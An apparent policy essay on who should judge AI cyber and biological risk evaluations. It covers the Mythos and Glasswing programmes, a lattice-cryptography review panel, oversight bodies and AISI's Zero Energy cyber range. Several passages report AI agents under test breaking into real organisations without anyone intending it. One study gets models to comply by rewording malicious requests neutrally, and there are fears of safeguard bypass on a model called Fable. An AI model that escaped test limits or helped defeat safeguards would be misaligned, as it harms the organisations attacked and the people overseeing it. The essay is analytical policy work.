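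Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, could judge how well protected such servers usually are and how long a skilled person would have needed. Incident responders investigate break-ins and remove the intruders, so they know how quickly defenders react. If defenders usually need an hour to react, an attack that takes 13 minutes would succeed where one that takes a day would fail, but if they need a week, both would succeed and the extra speed would hardly matter.

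Threat analysts follow criminal and state groups across many victims, and could tell whether the same people were carrying out similar attacks last year without AI. Security chiefs decide what an organisation repairs first, and know whether anyone is on duty overnight and whether the company can keep operating with a server switched off. Academic researchers often see less of live attacks, but they are good at working out what a result proves, and would ask how many other servers the tool had failed to break into. A panel made up only of penetration testers would know a lot about breaking into systems but less about what happens afterwards.

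Testers concentrate on software flaws partly because the results are easy to score. It is much harder to score how well a model helps an analyst sort through thousands of alerts or notice that someone is using a colleague's password. *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, in which 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. That was the most common way in, but the other 69% began with such things as stolen passwords, deceptive emails or access through a trusted supplier. CrowdStrike also argues that developers lack a large security company's view of what attackers do inside thousands of customers' networks.

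The 31% figure counts breaches rather than the damage they cause, and a single flaw in widely used software can expose many organisations at once. The share is also growing, and would grow further if exploits became easier to produce. AI can also help with attacks in the other 69%, for example by writing deceptive emails. The figure therefore supports testing more kinds of attack, but it is a poor reason to worry less about the kind that developers already test.

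### Why a capability score does not measure risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at the networking company Cisco, make the most careful version of the practitioners' argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They start from the usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some evidence of frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. It does not show whether attackers would bother to use the model or what damage would follow.

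They argue that attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack many more targets, takes little skill to use, or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who is likely to use the tool and what they want, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, shows why these factors matter. The FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails for almost nothing. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails never limited the scammers, although they allow that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools. They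 also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, researchers who test how well models write convincing emails have been measuring the wrong skill.

Their case study concerns attackers who use an ordinary chat assistant for help with small jobs. They wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what real attackers do. Each request had an openly malicious version and a neutral one, which might ask for help with a bug without mentioning what the code was for. Three leading models of the time complied with 90% to 99% of the neutral requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the requests in HarmBench, a public test with much more blatant requests. A developer that relied on HarmBench would have greatly overestimated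 how well its refusals worked against a discreet attacker.

The two researchers judged the risk to be moderate, even though the assistants almost never refused and were right about half the time. The assistants sped up techniques that attackers already knew, but did not enable a complete beginner to carry out an attack or a criminal to target many more victims.

The models in the study are now old, so the scores are of historical interest. The requests also left out some stages of an attack, including getting in and moving between machines, and the automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers. The framework produces no numbers for frequency or harm, so another practitioner could work through the same factors and call the risk high rather than "moderate".

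Still, the factors help show what has changed since. On 25 September 2026, a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites without supervision. Citing Reuters, Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the agents broke into about 100 companies over the next few weeks, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code models. Compared with the chat assistants, the campaign looks much worse on the factors that matter most to a criminal.

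| Factor | Chat assistants, 2025 | Agent campaign, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No large saving | About $50 per successful breach |
| Scale | No dramatic increase | Over 1,200 targets in a few weeks |
| Skill needed | Some technical knowledge | No further work after launch; skill needed for set-up unclear |
| Avoiding detection | No change | Not reported |
| Likely users | Many kinds of attacker, including state groups | One hacker in this case |
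| New kinds of attack | No, known techniques done faster | None reported |
| More attackers | Not many more | Probably, at this price |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the main objection to their approach, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testing a wide range gives early warning even when no criminal is using them yet. They reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. The autumn campaign supports both sides. Scores for coding and hacking had been rising for well over a year before agents became cheap enough to attack a thousand sites, so the scores gave a warning. But they did not show when an attack would become worth a criminal's money, which someone could only learn by looking at prices.

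### What AI testers could learn from cyber red teams

For decades, companies and armed forces have had cyber red teams attack their systems to find weak points. AI developers took up red-teaming only recently and largely invented their own version. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. The lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the four research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants appointed to assess models for the US government.

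They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers described agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the target or looking for ordinary software flaws, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Real attackers do not divide the work this way, because they take whichever way in is easiest.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* is mainly about whether people can attack an AI system, whereas a capability evaluation tests whether an AI can attack something else. Some of its advice applies to both, such as starting with a specific attacker. Cyber red teams write down an attacker's goals, resources and habits, then imitate them. A vague question such as "can this model hack a company?" might become "could a gang of five use it to lock a regional hospital's records before the night shift notices?" With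 the second question, the tester knows what to build and what time limit to set.

Another is to agree on rules of engagement, a document that sets out which systems the testers may attack, what is off limits, and who hears about the results and when. Sinha and colleagues say the owner should define the scope, protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish after a grace period. They say the testers should stay within the agreed limits and report flaws responsibly.

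This summer's accidents, in which agents under test attacked real organisations, are a strong reason to have such rules. The rules could have set out who must warn an accidental victim, how, and within how many hours. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a public tip-off address almost a month after documenting the breach. The rules would not have stopped the agents, because an agreement binds people and nobody intended the agents to get out.

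Software security also has a standard procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the two agree on time for a repair, and the details are published afterwards. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which AI developers needed something similar. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

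Some researchers think AI is too different from other software for this to work. They want separate disclosure centres and worry that the habits of cybersecurity would hold back a fast-changing field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* replies that attackers don't care which kind of flaw they use. That is a good answer for a model built into a larger product, but the critics have a point about repairs. Repairing a flaw before publishing it is possible only if a repair exists, and many AI flaws have no known fix. Cybersecurity has some experience of this problem. Engineers have never fully removed a class of processor flaws called Spectre, so they make them harder to exploit. There is much less reason to put cyber red teams in charge of biological tests, and Sinha and colleagues themselves say that a red team would need virologists or chemists when weapons are in scope.

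### What practitioners made of Mythos in May 2026

Claude Mythos Preview did more than any other model to start the current argument. Six weeks after Anthropic announced it, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026) reported that practitioners thought the early fears were overstated and described a gap between themselves and policymakers.

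*How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, took a position in between. It found "an essential truth" in Anthropic's announcement but noted that other models were also very good at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, though reproducing a result is easier than getting it first.

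Six months later, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The number in which AI reportedly carried out some of the attack rose from 13 to 79, or from 16% of the total to 45%. The database includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and 201 of its 289 entries since 2023 come from a single independent publisher. Some of the increase must reflect greater interest in the subject, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise.

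Governments and large companies have confirmed some serious cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the first five AI-agent attacks that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. On 16 November, Google's threat analysts said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The analysts found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Defenders can use that finding, which a test without defenders would not have produced.

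The practitioners were partly right. The September hacker used models that anyone could buy or download, not Mythos, which fits Schneier's point that one model was never the whole problem. But their reassurance did not last. Six weeks was too short a trial, and Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, so the lack of a disaster was weak evidence of what would have happened if criminals had been able to use it. The policymakers' broader fear, that AI would make hacking cheap and easy to repeat, had largely come true by October. In December AISI reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten its hardest simulated network, which removes one reason for calm. The practitioners described the situation in May fairly well, but anyone who treated their description as a forecast for the autumn would have prepared too little.

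### The cryptographers' panel of November 2026

Cryptographers recently had the chance to judge a developer's finding before the public saw it. Much of today's encryption would fail if someone built a large enough quantum computer, so NIST has been standardising replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The security of two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attack on those problems could undermine the replacements before most organisations had installed them.

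On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent results on lattices to several cryptographers. The recipients belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 specialists who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the panel released its assessment the same day.

The main result was a quantum attack on lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, the kind used in the two standards. If *n* is the size of each structured piece and the number of pieces stays fixed, the attack takes roughly *n* to the power log *n* steps, ignoring multipliers in the exponent. The number of steps grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2 to the power *n*, so the attack appears to seriously threaten anyone relying on the standards.

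The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why it is not. The formula describes how the work grows with *n* but omits multipliers that can be enormous. In the standards *n* is 256, so with base-2 logarithms and a multiplier of one, the formula would give 2^64 steps. The panel estimated that the real attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, even against the weakest settings. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding pieces while keeping *n* at 256, so an attack whose work grows more slowly with *n* matters less to them than it first appears.

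The panel therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also expected the attack to improve soon, and suggested using the highest practical security level, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. An official who had read only the headline result might have halted the move to the new standards. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits the next day, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography.

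The panel also asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a system resisted because it was strong or because the model barely attacked it. The same is true when a model fails a hacking test.

The arrangement had faults. Anthropic chose who saw the results first, and some panel members have commercial ties, including to IBM, the venture capital firm a16z and Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Rumours also spread before the results came out. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) traces them through a speculative article in Nature on 26 November and a cryptic social media post about the panel's new website. By 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption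 discoveries* (Otto, 2026) was reporting that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. Knodel praises the panel but finds it somewhat ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had added to the alarm. A permanent panel would probably attract less attention, because its existence would not be news.

More seriously, the panel's statement covered only the lattice results. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The public had a detailed independent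 assessment of an impractical attack, but only official and company statements about the weaknesses in systems already in use.

These unpublished findings led to the reported request for a pause. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the New York Times' account that the NSA wanted both companies to stop this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not broken encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power. He wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, that it was unclear whether every company had agreed, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Barrett (2026),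 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December. The companies' statement did not mention a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing a discovery but not slowing discovery itself. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. She co-founded Duality Technologies, as Fortune disclosed alongside her article. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in continuing the research, cited her argument in their statement.

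Her argument is convincing for the lattice work, where the attack is far from practical and designers can learn from it. It is less convincing for an attack that might soon work against systems in daily use, because a thief could use it before the owners replaced those systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, but many hospitals and utilities will probably take longer. Whether a pause would give them useful time depends on how close researchers in other countries are to the same discovery. Outside cryptographers could help judge that, but only if they could see the findings.

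### Jobs that practitioners could do

Practitioners' first job is threat modelling, before anyone writes a test. Threat analysts and incident responders could choose real attackers and describe what stops them today. Testers would then know which obstacle the AI model has to remove for the result to matter.

Penetration testers could then help design the test to include the security products and ordinary mistakes they find on real networks. Incident responders could play the defenders, so that a noisy attack risks being detected and stopped. CrowdStrike wants different tests for different industries, because a bank and a hospital face different attackers. This would make the results more useful to each industry but make models harder to compare.

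Practitioners could also provide human baselines by attempting the same tasks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want testers to report costs as well as success rates, and they cite a 2024 METR finding that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. Suppose a penetration tester reliably completes a simulated break-in after 40 hours at $150 an hour, which comes to $6,000. A model succeeds in one attempt out of four, and each attempt costs $200. Each success then costs $800 on average, less than a seventh of the human price, so a criminal who can tolerate failed attempts would choose the model despite its lower success rate.

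After the test, practitioners could read the logs and say whether the model did something difficult, got lucky or exploited a mistake in the test. They should publish their review under their own names and separately from the developer's report, as the cryptographers did with their assessment. Reviewers who disagree should be able to publish their reasons.

The most contested job would be voting on thresholds. Before testing starts, a panel could define "hardened" in OpenAI's Critical threshold, perhaps as describing systems that are fully updated, monitored by staff day and night, and have recently withstood a professional penetration test. Members could then vote on whether a particular model had reached the threshold.

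A binding vote would let people who lose nothing from a delay hold up a release, and some of them might want the model early for their own work. A published advisory vote would be a better start. It would need no new law, and a developer that overruled a nine-to-two panel vote would have to explain why. Practitioners have the strongest claim to decide what "hardened" means, because that is a factual question about their own work. Other people have as good a claim as they do to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is not that kind of question.

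### Objections

Security companies profit from alarm. CrowdStrike's article about better tests ends by promoting the company's guide, AI readiness service and conference, and a test that requires data from thousands of customers' networks would favour the few companies that have such data. A panel could reduce these conflicts of interest by publishing its members' interests, keeping them out of decisions about their own products, and including defenders who buy security products rather than sell them. Bias can also lead practitioners to understate risks. In May they were calmer than the officials, and a firm that hopes for early access to the next model has reason not to offend its developer.

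Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the best people. The American benchmark for covered models is classified, so an uncleared expert cannot see the tasks. At least five of the 21 cryptographers on the November panel work at institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. An American panel that required clearances would probably lose them. A small cleared group could handle the secret tasks while a larger group reviewed the general method, but the larger group would still have to take the secret results on trust.

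Every extra reviewer could also leak something. Unauthorised users reportedly got access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and several cryptographers had Anthropic's lattice results for two weeks while rumours grew, although Knodel does not blame any of them. But practitioners could do many jobs with little secret material. They can define a hardened system or write a threat model without seeing an unreleased model, and they can often judge an attack from edited logs that leave out the working exploit.

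The objection best supported by the record is that being good at defence does not make someone good at forecasting. People who deal with attacks every day know what attackers cannot yet do, and may assume that those limits will last. The usual remedy is to ask for predictions with dates and probabilities, then score them. In May 2026, for example, a panel could have estimated the chance that AI agents would break into at least 50 companies in a single campaign by the end of October. By Reuters' count, the September hacker's agents broke into about twice that many. After a few rounds, a developer or government would know which practitioners' forecasts to trust, and could compare them with those of researchers who track how fast the models are improving.

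## The claims of biologists, software maintainers, infrastructure operators and the public

Cybersecurity practitioners ask for a voice because of what they know, and biologists can do the same. A water company may know little about AI, but it will suffer if someone uses a model to hack its pumps, so it can reasonably ask for early warning and time to make repairs. The people who drink the water may have no expertise either, but their claim is that nobody should expose them to a serious risk without their consent.

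Knowledge, exposure and consent justify different roles. Knowing how a laboratory works qualifies someone to design a test or interpret its result. Exposure to an attack is a reason to tell someone about a dangerous model early and give them a say in when it is released. A right to consent is a right to help decide how much risk is acceptable, even for people who can't read a test log.

### Biologists and biosecurity specialists

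SecureBio, the nonprofit that designs biological tests, wants federal policy to give independent evaluators meaningful access to new models. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* treats the events of 2026 as a warning. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and this worked, but only because one company chose to act responsibly. Two months later, officials feared that people could get round the safeguards on another Anthropic model, Fable. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. SecureBio expects a similar scramble over biology, where officials would understand the danger less well.

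Companies often set the scope of outside biological testing, and no rule requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the government to require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or deploys. A developer that submitted its model and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. Evaluators would run the same tests in the same configuration on each model, so that scores were comparable. Some tests would cover refusals. BioTIER, for example, tests whether a model still declines dangerous requests when they are disguised and keeps answering harmless ones. SecureBio also wants a national standard under which developers would by default withhold advanced biological abilities from unverified users.

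The purchasing rule would influence any company that wants federal business, but not a developer that sells nothing to the government. The protection from lawsuits may be a weak incentive, because a developer that doesn't expect anyone to trace a biological attack to its model gains little from immunity. SecureBio would also be an obvious candidate for the testing work its proposal would create.

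Under the proposal, specialists would measure what a model can do, a role that fits their claim. SecureBio accepts that policymakers would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen then.

Fewer people can safely take part in biological testing than in cyber testing. A leaked software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once owners install a fix, but there may be no equivalent fix for a leaked answer that correctly explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. SecureBio describes biological risks as self-replicating and as favouring the attacker. It also notes that the dangerous level of ability is harder to define in biology, because a biological attack needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, while a cyberattack can happen entirely inside computers. Grading the most dangerous answers therefore requires rare expertise,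 and each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

That is a good reason to restrict who sees those answers, but much of the other work involves nothing as dangerous. A laboratory technician can judge whether a harmless substitute task demands the same manual skill as the real one. A statistician can check whether an uplift study had enough participants. Companies that screen DNA orders could describe in general terms where they rely on human judgement, without seeing what a model suggested.

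### Project Glasswing and the people who repair software

Software maintainers look after a program's code and decide which changes to accept. They have a claim to a voice in evaluation because they can tell whether a reported flaw is real and because they have to make the repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of what happens when an AI developer gives maintainers early access to a model.

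*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April and used it to scan their own code. By June they had more than 10,000 findings, and Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reported that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme in October and divided users into three tiers.

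Recorded fixes have fallen far behind reported findings. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November. Only 217 of them, about 0.6%, had a record of a fix. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes, about one for every 800 new findings. The 37,966 findings included roughly 1,654 duplicates.

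Anthropic's own figures, published three weeks later, look better, though the two counts probably cover different sets of findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for only 629, or about 12%. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic also has money, staff and full control of its systems, while volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time.

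Some of the checking has also moved to maintainers. In October, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) described OSS Scanner, a tool that sends model-written reports to open-source projects that opt in, without anyone at Anthropic reviewing them first. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may still have described ordinary bugs.

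Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, meaning that they are confirmed when checked. Curl's maintainers confirmed 15 of 34 reports, or 44%. Curl is a single, unusually well-tested library, so its rate can't be generalized to all software, and the scanner's reports didn't go through a review that other findings may have had. But the difference shows why an evaluation of a model's hacking ability should include maintainers' verdicts. An AI developer that assesses its own findings may count a harmless bug as a success.

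### Is early access a voice or a warning?

In the spring, Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. The White House then opposed expanding access to Mythos, citing security risks, while OpenAI argued for equipping trusted defenders quickly because attackers would not wait. Both sides were arguing about who should have the model, but access does not give a company any influence over how the developer tests the model or when it releases it.

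Early access by itself is therefore mostly a warning, though a valuable one, because a bank that can search its own software for flaws before criminals have a similar model may prevent a theft. To give its partners a say in the release, a developer could ask them beforehand how many of the model's findings they have confirmed, how many they have repaired, and how long the remaining repairs will take. It could then publish a summary of their answers. If power companies replied that they needed four months and the developer planned to release the model in one, it would have to explain why it was not waiting.

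Maintainers also have a strong claim to a say in when flaws are disclosed. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic intends to introduce a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for the most serious flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the period is usually negotiated. A short fixed period pushes slow companies to act and lets users know sooner that they are at risk. But a volunteer who receives ten serious reports in a week may be unable to fix all the flaws in time, and attackers could then read about the unfixed ones. Maintainers should help set the period because they know how long repairs take, and their users will be exposed to attack if it is too short.

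### Small operators and other countries

Many small utilities and hospitals lack the staff to use early access to a model, even if officials chose them as trusted partners under the US executive order. Kovacs reports that Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms to help secure operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. A small water company that already employs one of these firms could benefit. But the firm sells security services and may not describe its customers' needs accurately, so an association of small utilities would represent them better.

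Operators can say how exposed they are without access to an unreleased model. A hospital can explain that it updates certain scanners only when no patient needs them, and a utility can say whether anyone watches its network at night. Developers and governments could collect such answers every year and use them to decide how much warning to give operators. This would cost far less than giving every operator a powerful model, and it wouldn't create new places to steal one from.

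Other countries are exposed too, but most have little influence over testing. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of the international network of testing institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. In July the network completed its first best-practice guidance. Other countries can use it, but they were not members of the network that wrote it.

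The Fable episode shows how little protection foreign customers have. A hospital outside the United States could have lost a tool for defending its network because of an American order it had no chance to contest. An epidemic would also cross borders, and that exposure makes it hard to justify excluding other countries from decisions about biological risk. The case for excluding them from the most dangerous test material is stronger, because each government that holds it could lose or misuse it.

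### Who should sit on an oversight body?

Several groups published open letters on AI oversight in 2026. Pielemeier compared four of them in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) and found that they broadly agreed on the need for independent oversight of AI, but that few people had signed more than one. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead the project behind one of the letters. The table adds a fifth letter, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

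| Letter | Who wrote or signed it | Who should oversee AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | The letter asks the US government to help strengthen oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | The AI Evaluator Forum, with more than 200 signatures by November | Several outside organisations with deep technical expertise |
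| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | Researchers at two US think tanks, with 141 signatures | Independent evaluators using standards shared between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Companies, civil society, academics and technical experts working together |
| Oversight Board letter, 1 October | The board that reviews Meta's decisions about content | A diverse body, independent of the companies |

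The letters partly disagree because they concern different jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum wants people inside a company who can examine its models and practices, and technical expertise is a sensible requirement for that. The Forum asks for "differing viewpoints", but its conditions reserve no place for the public. It also describes this embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside oversight.

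Technical experts can also have too much in common. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism and share staff and board members with one another or with the AI industry. He notes exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Having worked at an AI company does not make someone's findings wrong, and they may have learned to test models there. But a panel whose members all worked in the same few places could agree on what risk is acceptable without noticing that outsiders would disagree.

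Sina Finance (2026) summarised the Oversight Board's letter as saying that an oversight body needs diverse members, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The Board is itself a partial model. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as 20 experts from around the world with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds. Its decisions on individual pieces of content are binding, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations.

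Meta's Oversight Board is diverse, but its members are not ordinary citizens. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, told Lawfare that they are experts in some area of social media regulation. They judge Meta's decisions against the company's published rules and international human rights law, a process he compared to judicial review. An AI board would have fewer agreed standards to apply, because nobody has agreed how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

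The board's openness would be easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends publishing each decision, how the body reached it and how the company responded. An AI body could publish its reasons for setting a threshold while keeping the dangerous test questions secret.

### How the public could have a say

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* shows a protest march in San Francisco on 11 July that stopped outside the offices of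 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Public opinion on AI varies between countries, so a panel of Americans could not speak for everyone an American model affects. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

Polls like these show that people are concerned, but not what level of risk they would accept after hearing the arguments. A citizens' panel could be a better way to find out. Its organisers would choose members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and give them several days with experts who disagree. The panel would then answer a narrow question, such as how large an increase in the chance of a deadly epidemic would justify holding back a model that also speeds up medical research. The government or standards body would have to publish a reply.

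Developers release models too often for a panel to meet before each release, but a panel could meet once a year to advise on thresholds that testers would apply to every new model.

Another option is to give members of the public seats on the body that sets the standards, with rules to prevent a developer from filling those seats with its supporters. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards signed by Oxfam, Transparency International and other groups, has useful rules for this. No single interest should dominate, and industry should have no part in choosing the members who represent other people. The body should make it practical for people with little money or time to take part, and should show how it dealt with their comments, including why it rejected some.

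Lay members' lack of technical knowledge is a good reason to keep them from scoring tests. A randomly chosen citizen will not know whether a tester gave a model enough computing time, or whether a laboratory exercise resembles work on a real pathogen. The climate letter similarly says that consultation should not reopen established science and that a majority's preference should not override it.

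How much risk is acceptable is a different kind of question. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and bring several new medicines years earlier. Biologists can argue about whether the new risk would be 1.5 or 5 in 1,000. But they can't tell from their training whether the medicines are worth the extra danger, and they have no better claim to decide that than the people who might fall ill.

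In practice the two questions are harder to separate. Experts choose which harms to estimate, and how they present a number can influence a panel's answer. In biology they may be unable to give a credible number. The panel would then have to say how much uncertainty it would tolerate before a release, which is also a value judgement. It would need experts who disagree openly, and enough time to question them.

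A panel chosen by lot lacks the authority that elected legislatures already have to make these choices, so it should advise a legislature or a regulator that answers to one. This would work only if officials published the thresholds, which the United States has not done for its covered models.

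## Whether tests of cyber, biological and coding ability show real danger

A test score only shows what a model did in a test, and people still have to judge how much harm would follow. Developers, officials, auditors and practitioners would have less to argue about if anyone could read the danger directly from the score. Researchers can partly check these judgements in hacking, because attacks are common, but they mostly can't in biology.

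### The hardest hacking test so far

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path for models to find. It also follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research computers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

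| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of a break-in fell by about 60% from the first Astra model to the second, which OpenAI released less than three months later. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

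How the models got in may matter more than the price. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model that can only repeat known techniques mainly threatens networks with known weaknesses, but one that can do its own research may also threaten better-maintained networks.

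AISI listed many reasons for caution about the range result. A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, which a real intruder would probably have had to do. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI ran the test with the models' own cyber safeguards off, so the result describes what someone could do after defeating those safeguards or stealing the model, which is more than an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra that the model is much harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

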